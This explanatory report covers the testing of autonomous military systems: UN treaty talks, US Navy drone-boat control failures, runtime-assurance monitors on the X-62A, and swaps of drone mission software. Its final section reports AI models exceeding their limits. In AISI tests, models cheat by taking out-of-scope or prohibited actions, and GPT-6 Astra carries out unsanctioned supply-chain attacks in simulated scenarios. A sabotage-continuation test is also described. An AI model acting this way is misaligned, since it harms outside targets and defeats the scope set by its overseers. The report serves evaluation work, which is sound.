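States have discussed common rules on these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons, such as those with indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

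Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December 2025, states should test the weapons, including with realistic simulations, so that people understand their capabilities and limits. States should also review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Because the draft mentions effects, it could cover the two-copy update if a state considers eight extra attacks significant.

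The draft said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. A drone that gradually learned to obey recalls more slowly would arguably comply, because its targets, area and mission length could stay the same.

The provision on stopping was also loose. States should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A drone that does not respond to any recall command but shuts itself down after an hour would be acceptable under this wording.

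On 3 September 2026, before negotiators adopted the text, the chair presented a revision, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had made "material" the standard term because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. The American directive's "substantially differ" is ambiguous too, but "material" gives little more help to a tester deciding whether a tracker update qualifies. The chair had also removed a paragraph because some states objected to "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Austria said that the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

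Most of the states that spoke first could accept the text. South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood, and Australia and Japan broadly supported it. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further and wanted to keep the text's two tiers, which prohibit some systems and regulate others. Britain found the text clearer and more concise but was still studying the changes. France reminded the others that the text was not a treaty.

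The group agreed its report in the early hours of 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it significantly watered down. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

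### The mandate for 2028

The Convention's review conference ran from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

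Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. More than 100 states favoured a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on reporting by The Guardian and the Associated Press. It also reports that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits, and that Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one.

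Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could apply to control behaviour if "unpredictable" covers how a weapon responds to its operators as well as what it attacks. For now, each state decides for itself whether an update like the two-copy recall needs a new legal review.

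## The US Navy's drone boats in 2025: control failures seen in trials

The US Navy had three control failures with drone boats in 2025. In May, more than a dozen boats rejected their operators' inputs and stopped. In June, a drone boat under tow started its engine and capsized the boat towing it. In July, one drone boat ran over another that had stalled. The reports mention no serious injuries. The Navy has said little about the causes, so most of the detail comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

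### One company's boat, another company's software

The Navy was rushing to acquire drone boats. In 2023 the Pentagon had launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to buy thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them, Reuters reported in August 2025. One of the main boats was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat from BlackSea Technologies. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of GARCs a month.

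A GARC can run by remote control or by itself. The autonomy software came from other companies, including Anduril and the defence contractor L3Harris. Buying boats and software separately lets the Navy replace a poor program without replacing the boats. But the boat's own controls and the added software must then be consistent at every moment about who is in command. Ukraine's sea drones mostly avoid this problem because a person steers them remotely.

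### May: the boats that stopped

The Wall Street Journal first reported the May exercise in November 2025. According to a passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them "dead" in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels. Personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled. Neither account specifies which inputs the boats rejected.

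The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety and security violations and of misleading guidance from Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. Both accounts could be true, because a crew can respond safely to a dangerous fault.

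According to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril attributes the incident to a software fault that was fixed before testing resumed. No independent confirmation of the fix is public.

### June: the boat that started

On the afternoon of 23 June, support boats were towing GARC drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test of the drones' autonomy software. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, according to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). One drone suddenly accelerated past the support boat towing it and capsized that boat. The captain went into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

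A Navy spokesperson said the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy has not confirmed this.

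The boat acted on the command while a person was towing it, which is a fault whether the command came from a careless operator or a computer error. A tow setting that physically disconnected the engine would have kept the boat in neutral in either case. The Navy ended the test early, halted activity for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures, which it did not describe.

### July: the boat that kept going

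The third failure came during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision. From the footage, The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's competitor Saronic, and the boat that hit it as a GARC.

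A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a mix of software failures and human error caused both the June and July incidents. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This is the best public evidence that the link between the suppliers' systems was at fault, but it comes from one anonymous source. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

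It is also unclear whether the moving boat disobeyed an order. Reuters does not report that an operator told it to stop, or say whether it was supposed to avoid obstacles by itself. If nobody sent a stop order, the collision shows poor obstacle avoidance or poor supervision, and is not evidence of how the boat responds to a stop order.

After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, two people told Reuters. Neither the Pentagon nor L3Harris explained the pause, and Reuters did not report that L3Harris's software was controlling either boat in the collision. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy office that bought drone boats also came under review after a series of setbacks.

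### How two working parts make a faulty boat

The following sequence is illustrative. No report documents it, though it would fit the Navy's description of the June accident. One company built the boat and its engine controller, another wrote the autonomy software, and the controller and the software each have a mode called "standby".

1. Before the tow, an operator puts the boat in standby, and the controller puts the engine in neutral.
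2. On the way out of the harbour, a technician starts the autonomy computer to load the day's route.
3. The autonomy software detects that the boat is in standby. It calculates the speed needed to reach the first point on the route and sends the controller a throttle command. Its designers thought this was harmless because they assumed that a boat in standby ignores such commands.
4. The controller receives a valid command from a computer it is set to trust. Its designers assumed that nobody would send a throttle command to a boat in standby without wanting it to move. The controller leaves standby and engages the engine.
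5. The boat accelerates, and the towline pulls the support boat over.
6. The technician presses "stop". The autonomy software still has the boat recorded as being in standby, where there is nothing to stop, so it sends no order. The technician's screen still reads "standby".

Each company had tested its own part. The boatbuilder left a boat in standby all day with no autonomy computer running, and it never moved. The software company ran its program thousands of times against a simulated boat. Its engineers had written the simulation to ignore throttle commands in standby because they mistakenly believed that real boats did, so these tests could not reveal the error.

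The companies could agree on a written definition of standby, but it would be safer to make the controller refuse every throttle command until it receives a separate "take control" message that an operator has confirmed. That would protect the support boat even if one company misread the definition.

Testing the parts separately also covers far fewer situations than testing them together. If the controller has four modes (off, standby, remote and autonomous) and the software has five (off, standby, planning, under way and stopping), the two companies between them have $4 + 5 = 9$ modes to test. The complete boat has $4 \times 5 = 20$ pairs of modes. Most of these pairs should never occur, and testers need to check that the boat can't enter them or is safe if it does.

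Two of the pairs can cause control failures. If the controller is in remote while the software is under way, the operator and the software are both sending steering commands. If the controller is in autonomous while the software is off, the boat idles, because the controller accepts commands only from the software and the software sends none. From the shore this would look much like the May exercise, although no report gives it as the cause.

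An update can create such a disagreement in a boat that used to work. If the software company changes what its program sends during standby, the boatbuilder, whose own code hasn't changed, has no obvious reason to repeat its tests. Someone has to be responsible for testing the combined system step by step, as the Pentagon's AI guidebook advises.

### Stopping dead in the water

A boat that idles when it can't interpret its orders is following a common fail-safe rule, since stopping is usually the least harmful response. A boat stays afloat when its engine idles, whereas a drone aircraft that cuts its engine falls. A stationary boat also does much less damage than one speeding on a bad command. Idling would have been the right response in June.

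Stopping is a poor response when other vessels are close. If one boat stops 300 metres ahead of another travelling at 30 knots (about 15 metres a second), an operator has about 20 seconds to notice, decide and send a stop order. An operator busy diagnosing the stalled boat may not notice the second one in time. A stopped boat also drifts, and a one-knot current would carry it about 18 kilometres during a ten-hour night, possibly into a shipping lane.

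The rule was designed for one boat and is even riskier in a large group. Boats that run the same software can all stop at once for the same reason, which can leave a dozen obstacles in the water at night.

Idling can also hide a control failure from testers. If they score a recall by whether the boat stopped, a boat that rejects the recall and idles instead of returning will pass. A boat that idles but does not let a person steer has not handed back control either. A better fail-safe would keep a simple remote-control channel that bypasses the autonomy software, turn on the boat's lights, and warn nearby boats that it has stopped. Before each mission, the commander would also choose whether the fail-safe should make the boat stop, hold its position or move out of the way.

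### Are trials supposed to go wrong?

The Pentagon described its drone tests to Reuters as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry". In its defence, Anduril says that large integration events bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. It also says it fails often because it tests constantly.

Much of this is right. The two companies in the illustrative sequence could have tested their parts separately for years without finding the fault that a first joint trial would have revealed in an afternoon. It is also far better for boats to stop during an exercise than during a war. Anduril gives a good example from its Altius drone. Routine checks at a separate site showed that a software problem was making the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew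 the drone two days later.

The boat failures came to light differently. As far as public reports show, none of them came from a planned authority test.

| Incident | What the Navy was doing | Planned authority test? | A test that could have looked for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Launching 30 boats | None reported | Switch a few boats between software and remote control, then recall them |
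| June | Towing boats to the test area | No, the test had not begun | Send throttle commands to a boat in its tow setting, on land with the propeller removed |
| July | Showcasing several boats | None reported | Put a dummy hull in a boat's path and order the boat to stop |

Planned tests for control failures are safer, because testers who expect that a boat might start its engine don't tow it behind a small boat with a captain aboard. Testers also know how many orders they sent, so they can calculate a failure rate, whereas an accident shows only that the failure can happen.

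Anduril says the reported failures are a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. The total matters less than how many of those tests could have exposed the same fault. The same was true of the patrol drone's 300 recalls, only ten of which came during a chase.

In an interview with Albergotti (2025, *Anduril CEO*), Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blamed rivals for the bad press. They may well have tipped off reporters, but the most serious warning about the May exercise came from four sailors in a Navy report.

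The timing is a bigger problem for the defence. Defense Tech Signals' *Editor’s Brief*, an opinion newsletter, argues that test failures are normal, but that a company can't advertise its products as ready for battle and then excuse their faults by calling them prototypes. The Navy was in a similar position, because by August 2025 BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs while the Navy was still finding out whether the boats and the software worked together. The boats themselves may have been ready for production, but a drone boat also needs software that is ready.

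### What has changed since

Little has been made public about repairs beyond the Navy's added safety procedures after June and Anduril's statement that it fixed the fault from May. No retest of any of the three failures is publicly known, and neither is an explanation of what went wrong between the boats and the software in July.

The Navy has moved on to larger vessels. Seven companies began testing uncrewed systems at sea in the summer of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). In April, Seapower (2026) reported that Anduril was testing its autonomy software at sea every day on a stand-in vessel. Daily trials with a complete vessel are a good way to find conflicts between components if testers regularly interrupt the vessel and take control. There appear to be no public figures on how often these vessels stop when ordered to.

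On 29 September the Navy ordered 30 medium drone ships. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, called the order an important step in an area where the Navy had long struggled. Three companies will build the ships for around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). By the end of October a medium drone vessel was on its first deployment (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). Support crews could tow the speedboats that stalled in 2025 ashore overnight, but a larger ship that stalls far from port will be harder to retrieve and a worse obstacle for anything behind it.

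## The X-62A: flying software that changes between flights

In 2022 and 2023, engineers working with the US Air Force rewrote the X-62A's software overnight and flew the jet the next morning. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which put software that had learned to dogfight in simulation in control of a real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first of these flights to early December 2022.

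The main aim of the dogfights was to start testing AI in the air, not to win. The Air Force had kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems because of the risk, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was the problem to solve so that the school could start this testing.

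### Twenty-one flights and 100,000 lines of changes

The team made 21 flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers also retrained the AI every day.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in just over a second.

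Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI at any time. Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights, but this claim does not cover the other flights. If no pilot had to take over on any of the 21 flights, and the software had stayed the same throughout, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a takeover per flight would be 13%. But the software kept changing, and for a version that flew only once, without a takeover, the upper bound is 95%. Even a version that needed a takeover on 90% of flights would have a 10% chance of completing a single flight without one.

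The flights were therefore safe mostly because of the precautions around the AI. They are weak evidence about any one version of it.

According to a Pentagon statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team developed ways to train and test the AI's compliance with safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions, "in advance of formal verification methods". It did the same for what the Pentagon called ethical requirements, which included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. These tests cover the second item on the checklist, keeping to assigned limits. The statement gives no figures for how often the AI broke a rule, so outsiders can't tell whether compliance improved or worsened as the software changed.

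The Pentagon also did not tell DefenseScoop who had won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat. He added that a person could supervise the AI but would lose by trying to intervene, because even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. If he is right, air forces will be under pressure to give people less opportunity to stop the AI, and relying on a pilot to switch it off is a poor safeguard when one is most needed.

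The tests were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. An order to stop is much easier to deliver when the radio isn't jammed and two people are in the cockpit.

### How runtime assurance works

In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this story to introduce runtime assurance, which can supervise an AI the same way Auto GCAS supervised the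 student.

Runtime assurance has three parts:

1. A complex controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network, or a person.
2. A simple monitor predicts whether the aircraft could still stay within its limits if it carried out that command.
3. If it could, the command goes through. If not, a proven backup controller takes over and flies a recovery.

Suppose an aircraft must not go below 1,500 metres, and the AI keeps commanding a dive that takes 400 metres to pull out of. The backup must take over by 1,900 metres, or the aircraft will drop below the limit. If the aircraft is losing 150 metres a second and the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft drops 15 metres between checks.

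| Height now | Height at the next check | Lowest point if recovery starts at the next check | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,930 m | 1,915 m | 1,515 m | Lets the dive continue |
| 1,915 m | 1,900 m | 1,500 m | Lets the dive continue |
| 1,900 m | 1,885 m | 1,485 m | Starts the recovery now |

The aircraft levels out at exactly 1,500 metres. An engineer would add a margin.

The switching height varies. At the same dive angle and g-force, the height lost in a pull-out grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft flying 50% faster would lose about 900 metres and would have to switch by 2,400 metres. This is why many monitors repeatedly simulate the recovery during the flight. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. A monitor has to act at the last point from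 which the backup can still keep the aircraft within the limit, which may be well before the aircraft reaches it.

### Why the AI can change

The monitor in this example keeps the aircraft above 1,500 metres whatever the AI proposes. If engineers retrain the AI and the new version only dives, the backup will pull the aircraft up every time, keeping it above that height even though it is useless as a fighter. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller.

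By the rule of three, showing that each of 20 retrained versions drops below the floor in at most 1% of dives would take $20 \times 300 = 6{,}000$ trials without a violation. If the monitor stays the same, 300 such trials of the monitor and backup could support the same claim for all 20 versions, as long as the trials include the kinds of dive that later versions fly. Testers would still have to check how well each version fights.

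The claim about the floor holds only under certain conditions, and the same numbers show what happens when one of them fails.

**The sensors must be accurate.** If the altimeter reads 100 metres too high, the backup takes over at a true height of 1,800 metres and the aircraft sinks to 1,400.

**The backup must be able to recover the aircraft from any situation the AI puts it in.** If the jet is heavier than the engineers assumed and needs 500 metres to recover, it also ends up at 1,400 metres. A new version of the AI can cause a similar failure by flying in ways the old one never did. For example, it might fly upside down when the engineers designed the recovery for an upright aircraft.

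**An update must not change the monitor or reduce its computing time.** Suppose the new AI shares a computer with the monitor and uses so much processing capacity that the monitor runs once a second instead of ten times. At 1,930 metres, the monitor still calculates as if the next check will come after a 15-metre drop, so it lets the dive continue. The next check comes at 1,780 metres, and the aircraft bottoms out at 1,380. Comparing the monitor's code before and after the update would show no difference.

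For these reasons, engineers treat runtime assurance as one safeguard among several. Hobbs and colleagues say it adds to confidence in a controller, but some confidence in the controller itself is still needed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a proposed flight test of an AI wingman, includes a safety pilot ready to take over, extra space between the aircraft, and a requirement to simulate every scenario before the flight.

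### The monitor in flight

The X-62A later flew with a monitor of this kind. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 with a system called Guardrails, which blends the backup in gradually. If $h$ is the smallest margin to any limit that the system predicts during a recovery, the aircraft carries out the command

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

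where $\beta$ sets how sharply the backup comes in. For illustration, let $\beta$ be 1 per 100 metres. With 300 metres to spare, the backup supplies 5% of the command. At 100 metres it supplies 37%, and when no margin is left it supplies all of it.

The pilot's job was to try to break the limits. He tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and descend through a floor at 18,700, and he flew at the edge of a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. Guardrails kept the jet within these limits in all 14 planned tests. The jet did exceed its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the simple model the engineers had based the system on. It also bobbed near the height limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Fourteen passes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, so most of the confidence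 has to come from the mathematics, and Singletary and colleagues stress that the mathematics depends on the model of the aircraft.

A person was flying in all these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar filter applied to a neural network trained to fly by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. In principle the filter works the same way whether a person or an AI proposes the commands, but an AI can send commands faster than a person can, and it may bring the aircraft to a limit from directions that no test pilot thought to try.

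### Which orders can be written as limits

A monitor needs a limit that it can calculate, usually an inequality. For a height floor it is

$$h_1 = \text{height} - 1{,}500 \ge 0$$

and for keeping 30 metres from another aircraft it is

$$h_2 = \text{distance} - 30 \ge 0$$

An aircraft that has to satisfy both constraints can use the smaller value, $h = \min(h_1, h_2)$, and stays safe as long as $h$ doesn't fall below zero. Geofences, speed limits and the end of a mission's permitted time can be written the same way.

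Obedience is harder to express this way. The patrol drone, for example, ignored recalls while its tracker was locked onto a boat. Its engineers could send recalls straight to a monitor whose backup flies the drone home, so that no change to the tracker could block them. That would fix the fault, and it is probably the best use of runtime assurance for control behaviour. But the monitor would then need a way to check whether a recall was genuine. Cryptography can confirm which console sent it, but not whether the person at the console was authorised to send it, or whether the ship's captain outranks headquarters on this mission.

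Asking for input at the right time is even harder. An engineer can set a limit such as "visibility is above 500 metres", and the drone can alert its operator when fog reduces visibility below that. But no sensor measures whether a situation is unlike anything in the trials, or whether a reasonable commander would want to know about it.

| Item | Can a monitor enforce it? | What it leaves to other tests |
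|---|---|---|
| 1. Stops when told | Partly, if the order bypasses the AI and the backup carries it out | Whether the order arrives and the backup suits the moment |
| 2. Keeps to its area, time, targets and tools | Yes for area, height and time | Whether it has identified the target correctly |
| 3. Asks for input or hands back control | Only for conditions that a sensor can measure | Unfamiliar or ambiguous situations |
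| 4. Obeys only authorised people | No | Checking the sender and settling conflicting orders |
| 5. Follows its lost-link orders | Mostly, with a timer and a backup for each order | Whether the commander's choice was loaded correctly |
| 6. Reports truthfully | Partly, by comparing the reported mode with the aircraft's movement | False reports that fit the movement |

The X-62A flights with Guardrails tested only the second item, but they also showed how it can conflict with the first and fourth. In one test the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the geofence, and the system held the jet parallel to it. That is a success if the geofence is right, but if the pilot had needed to cross it to avoid another aircraft, the system would have overridden the person in command. The pilot of the X-62A could disengage Guardrails and did so at the end of one test. For an aircraft without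 a pilot, somebody has to decide who may switch the monitor off, and testers should check that the switch works while the monitor is intervening.

### Swapping the software on uncrewed fighters

Kendall said ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force hopes to field at least 1,000, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). The two prototypes are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

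Their software has two parts. Flight autonomy, which the aircraft's maker supplies, handles take-off, level flight, navigation between set points, and landing. Mission autonomy turns a pilot's or operator's basic directions into complex actions, and can come from another company. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a standard the Air Force owns, defines how the two connect, so that any compliant mission software should run on any compliant aircraft.

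In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace, and followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that on 24 February the YFQ-44A flew a set of tests under Shield AI's Hivemind, switched to Anduril's Lattice in the air, and repeated the tests before landing.

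The Air Force argues that this separation allows frequent updates without endangering the aircraft's basic safety. In its slides, the Air Force's Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC) states that the standard "minimizes" the effect of new capabilities on airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly. For a related set of mission systems, AFLCMC claims that updates have no effect on airworthiness because the flight and safety functions are isolated. As with runtime assurance, the reasoning is that engineers can freely change the complex part if the part that keeps the aircraft safe stays the same.

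An airworthy drone can still ignore a recall, however, even while it holds its height and speed perfectly. Mission software interprets much of what the operator wants, so every swap replaces the part most likely to affect whether the drone follows commands. There appears to be no public list of the tests the Air Force repeats after a swap, and the Pentagon's directive leaves the extent of retesting largely to its director of operational testing. Aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the two kinds of software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. That at least gives somebody the job of looking for faults between components, like those in the Navy's drone boats.

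Testing could grow quickly. If Sidekick, Hivemind and Lattice all ran on both aircraft, there would be six combinations. If each program were updated monthly and testers wanted 300 clean recalls for each combination, they would need 1,800 recalls a month. They could avoid most of these by sending recalls directly to the flight software, which can already navigate and land. Public descriptions of the aircraft do not make clear which part receives a recall.

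Swapping programs mid-flight would be a very good way to test whether a software change affects how the drone responds to human commands. Testers could recall the drone under one program, switch to the other, and recall it again, with the aircraft and weather unchanged. If the drone failed to respond to one recall in ten under the new program, 30 recalls would have a 96% chance of including at least one failure.

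### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force, and announced on 21 May that the YFQ-42A was flying again. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design.

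The fault was in the kind of basic flight software that engineers must be able to rely on when they change everything else. No public account suggests that the drone disobeyed an order or that a swap of mission software contributed. A backup recovery also depends on correct weight and balance figures. If the monitor and the backup use the same wrong figures, the monitor will predict a safe recovery that the aircraft cannot fly.

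Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the Air Force's choice to accept risk in testing instead of in operations (Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). That choice is sensible for an uncrewed prototype over a desert, but it works only for faults that testing can expose. A miscalculated weight shows up soon after take-off, whereas a fault that blocks recall may not show up until somebody sends a recall command.

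### From test flights to missiles

The Air Force later chose Lattice for the programme's next phase. Prus reports in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* that Anduril plans to test it across the aircraft's full range of flight conditions, with operational users overseeing some flights. Anduril admits that it needed to explain better why its software took particular actions during tests, and it has since built tools to show pilots the reasons for a drone's decisions. These tools could help with truthful reporting if testers check the explanations against what the drone did.

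The people giving the orders have changed too. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by 1 December a YFQ-42A had fired a real air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. If a fighter pilot and a ground operator can both command an armed drone, testers need to send it conflicting orders, such as an attack order from the pilot followed by a recall from the ground, and repeat the test whenever the mission software changes.

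## Frontier AI models: tests that look for disobedience, and what they found in 2026

A recall sent to a drone is a coded message with one meaning, but the Pentagon is also buying AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). Such agents are usually built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also sell these models to civilians, so civilian tests of them are evidence about software that officers may soon rely on.

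That evidence goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that pace, a supplier would replace its model before a six-month military test programme ended.

Repeating the tests for each version needn't be expensive. In AISI's December test of hacking skill, a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 trials of an agent would cost about $50,000, less than any navy would have to spend on 300 live recall flights. Testers who ran 100 copies at once would finish in two days.

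### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the company's models could be used. According to a blog post, *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". On 1 September the commerce secretary said the government trusted Anthropic again, but two days later a Pentagon under secretary said the designation was still in effect.

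The June memorandum reflects the Pentagon's concern by barring companies from blocking or disabling AI systems that the forces depend on. A commander can't plan operations that depend on a tool whose maker may forbid its use, and governments answer for how a country fights in a way that companies don't. The best argument for Anthropic's refusal is that a maker knows its model's faults, and that a contract allowing every lawful use doesn't make the model reliable enough to choose targets. The 2026 test results support that caution, and some of the worst came from Anthropic's own models.

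The dispute also creates a problem for testers. An agent may refuse a lawful order from an authorised officer because the maker trained its model to decline certain tasks. Testers need to know which refusals the maker intended before they can count a refusal as a fault.

### Tests with scope as the pass mark

Most tests of frontier models measure skill. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden string of characters. AISI also counts how often models cheat, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. This count is an authority test for the second item on the checklist, keeping to assigned limits.

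In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's newest models, did so in 12.6% of tests, according to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026). AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and believes it caught every attempt, though it can't count any it missed. It warns that more capable models may try harder to hide them.

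In another AISI test, the model receives a record of earlier steps in which it has begun to sabotage safety research, and testers check whether it continues. AISI used this test on early versions of two Claude models before Anthropic released them. A navy could run a similar test by starting a trial with its patrol drone already outside the patrol area and checking whether it turns back.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

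AISI's most detailed scope test concerns supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target uses. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios. In each, the model under test has a hard hacking exercise, a list of the networks that are in scope, and internet access that seems to be on by accident. Most scenarios begin with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed.
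2. A second AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, plays the network, the websites and the people. No command reaches a real system.
3. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that are supposed to block attacks of this kind.
4. They recorded how far each run went, from studying an outside project, through creating a fake identity, to delivering malicious code.

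Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders. GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

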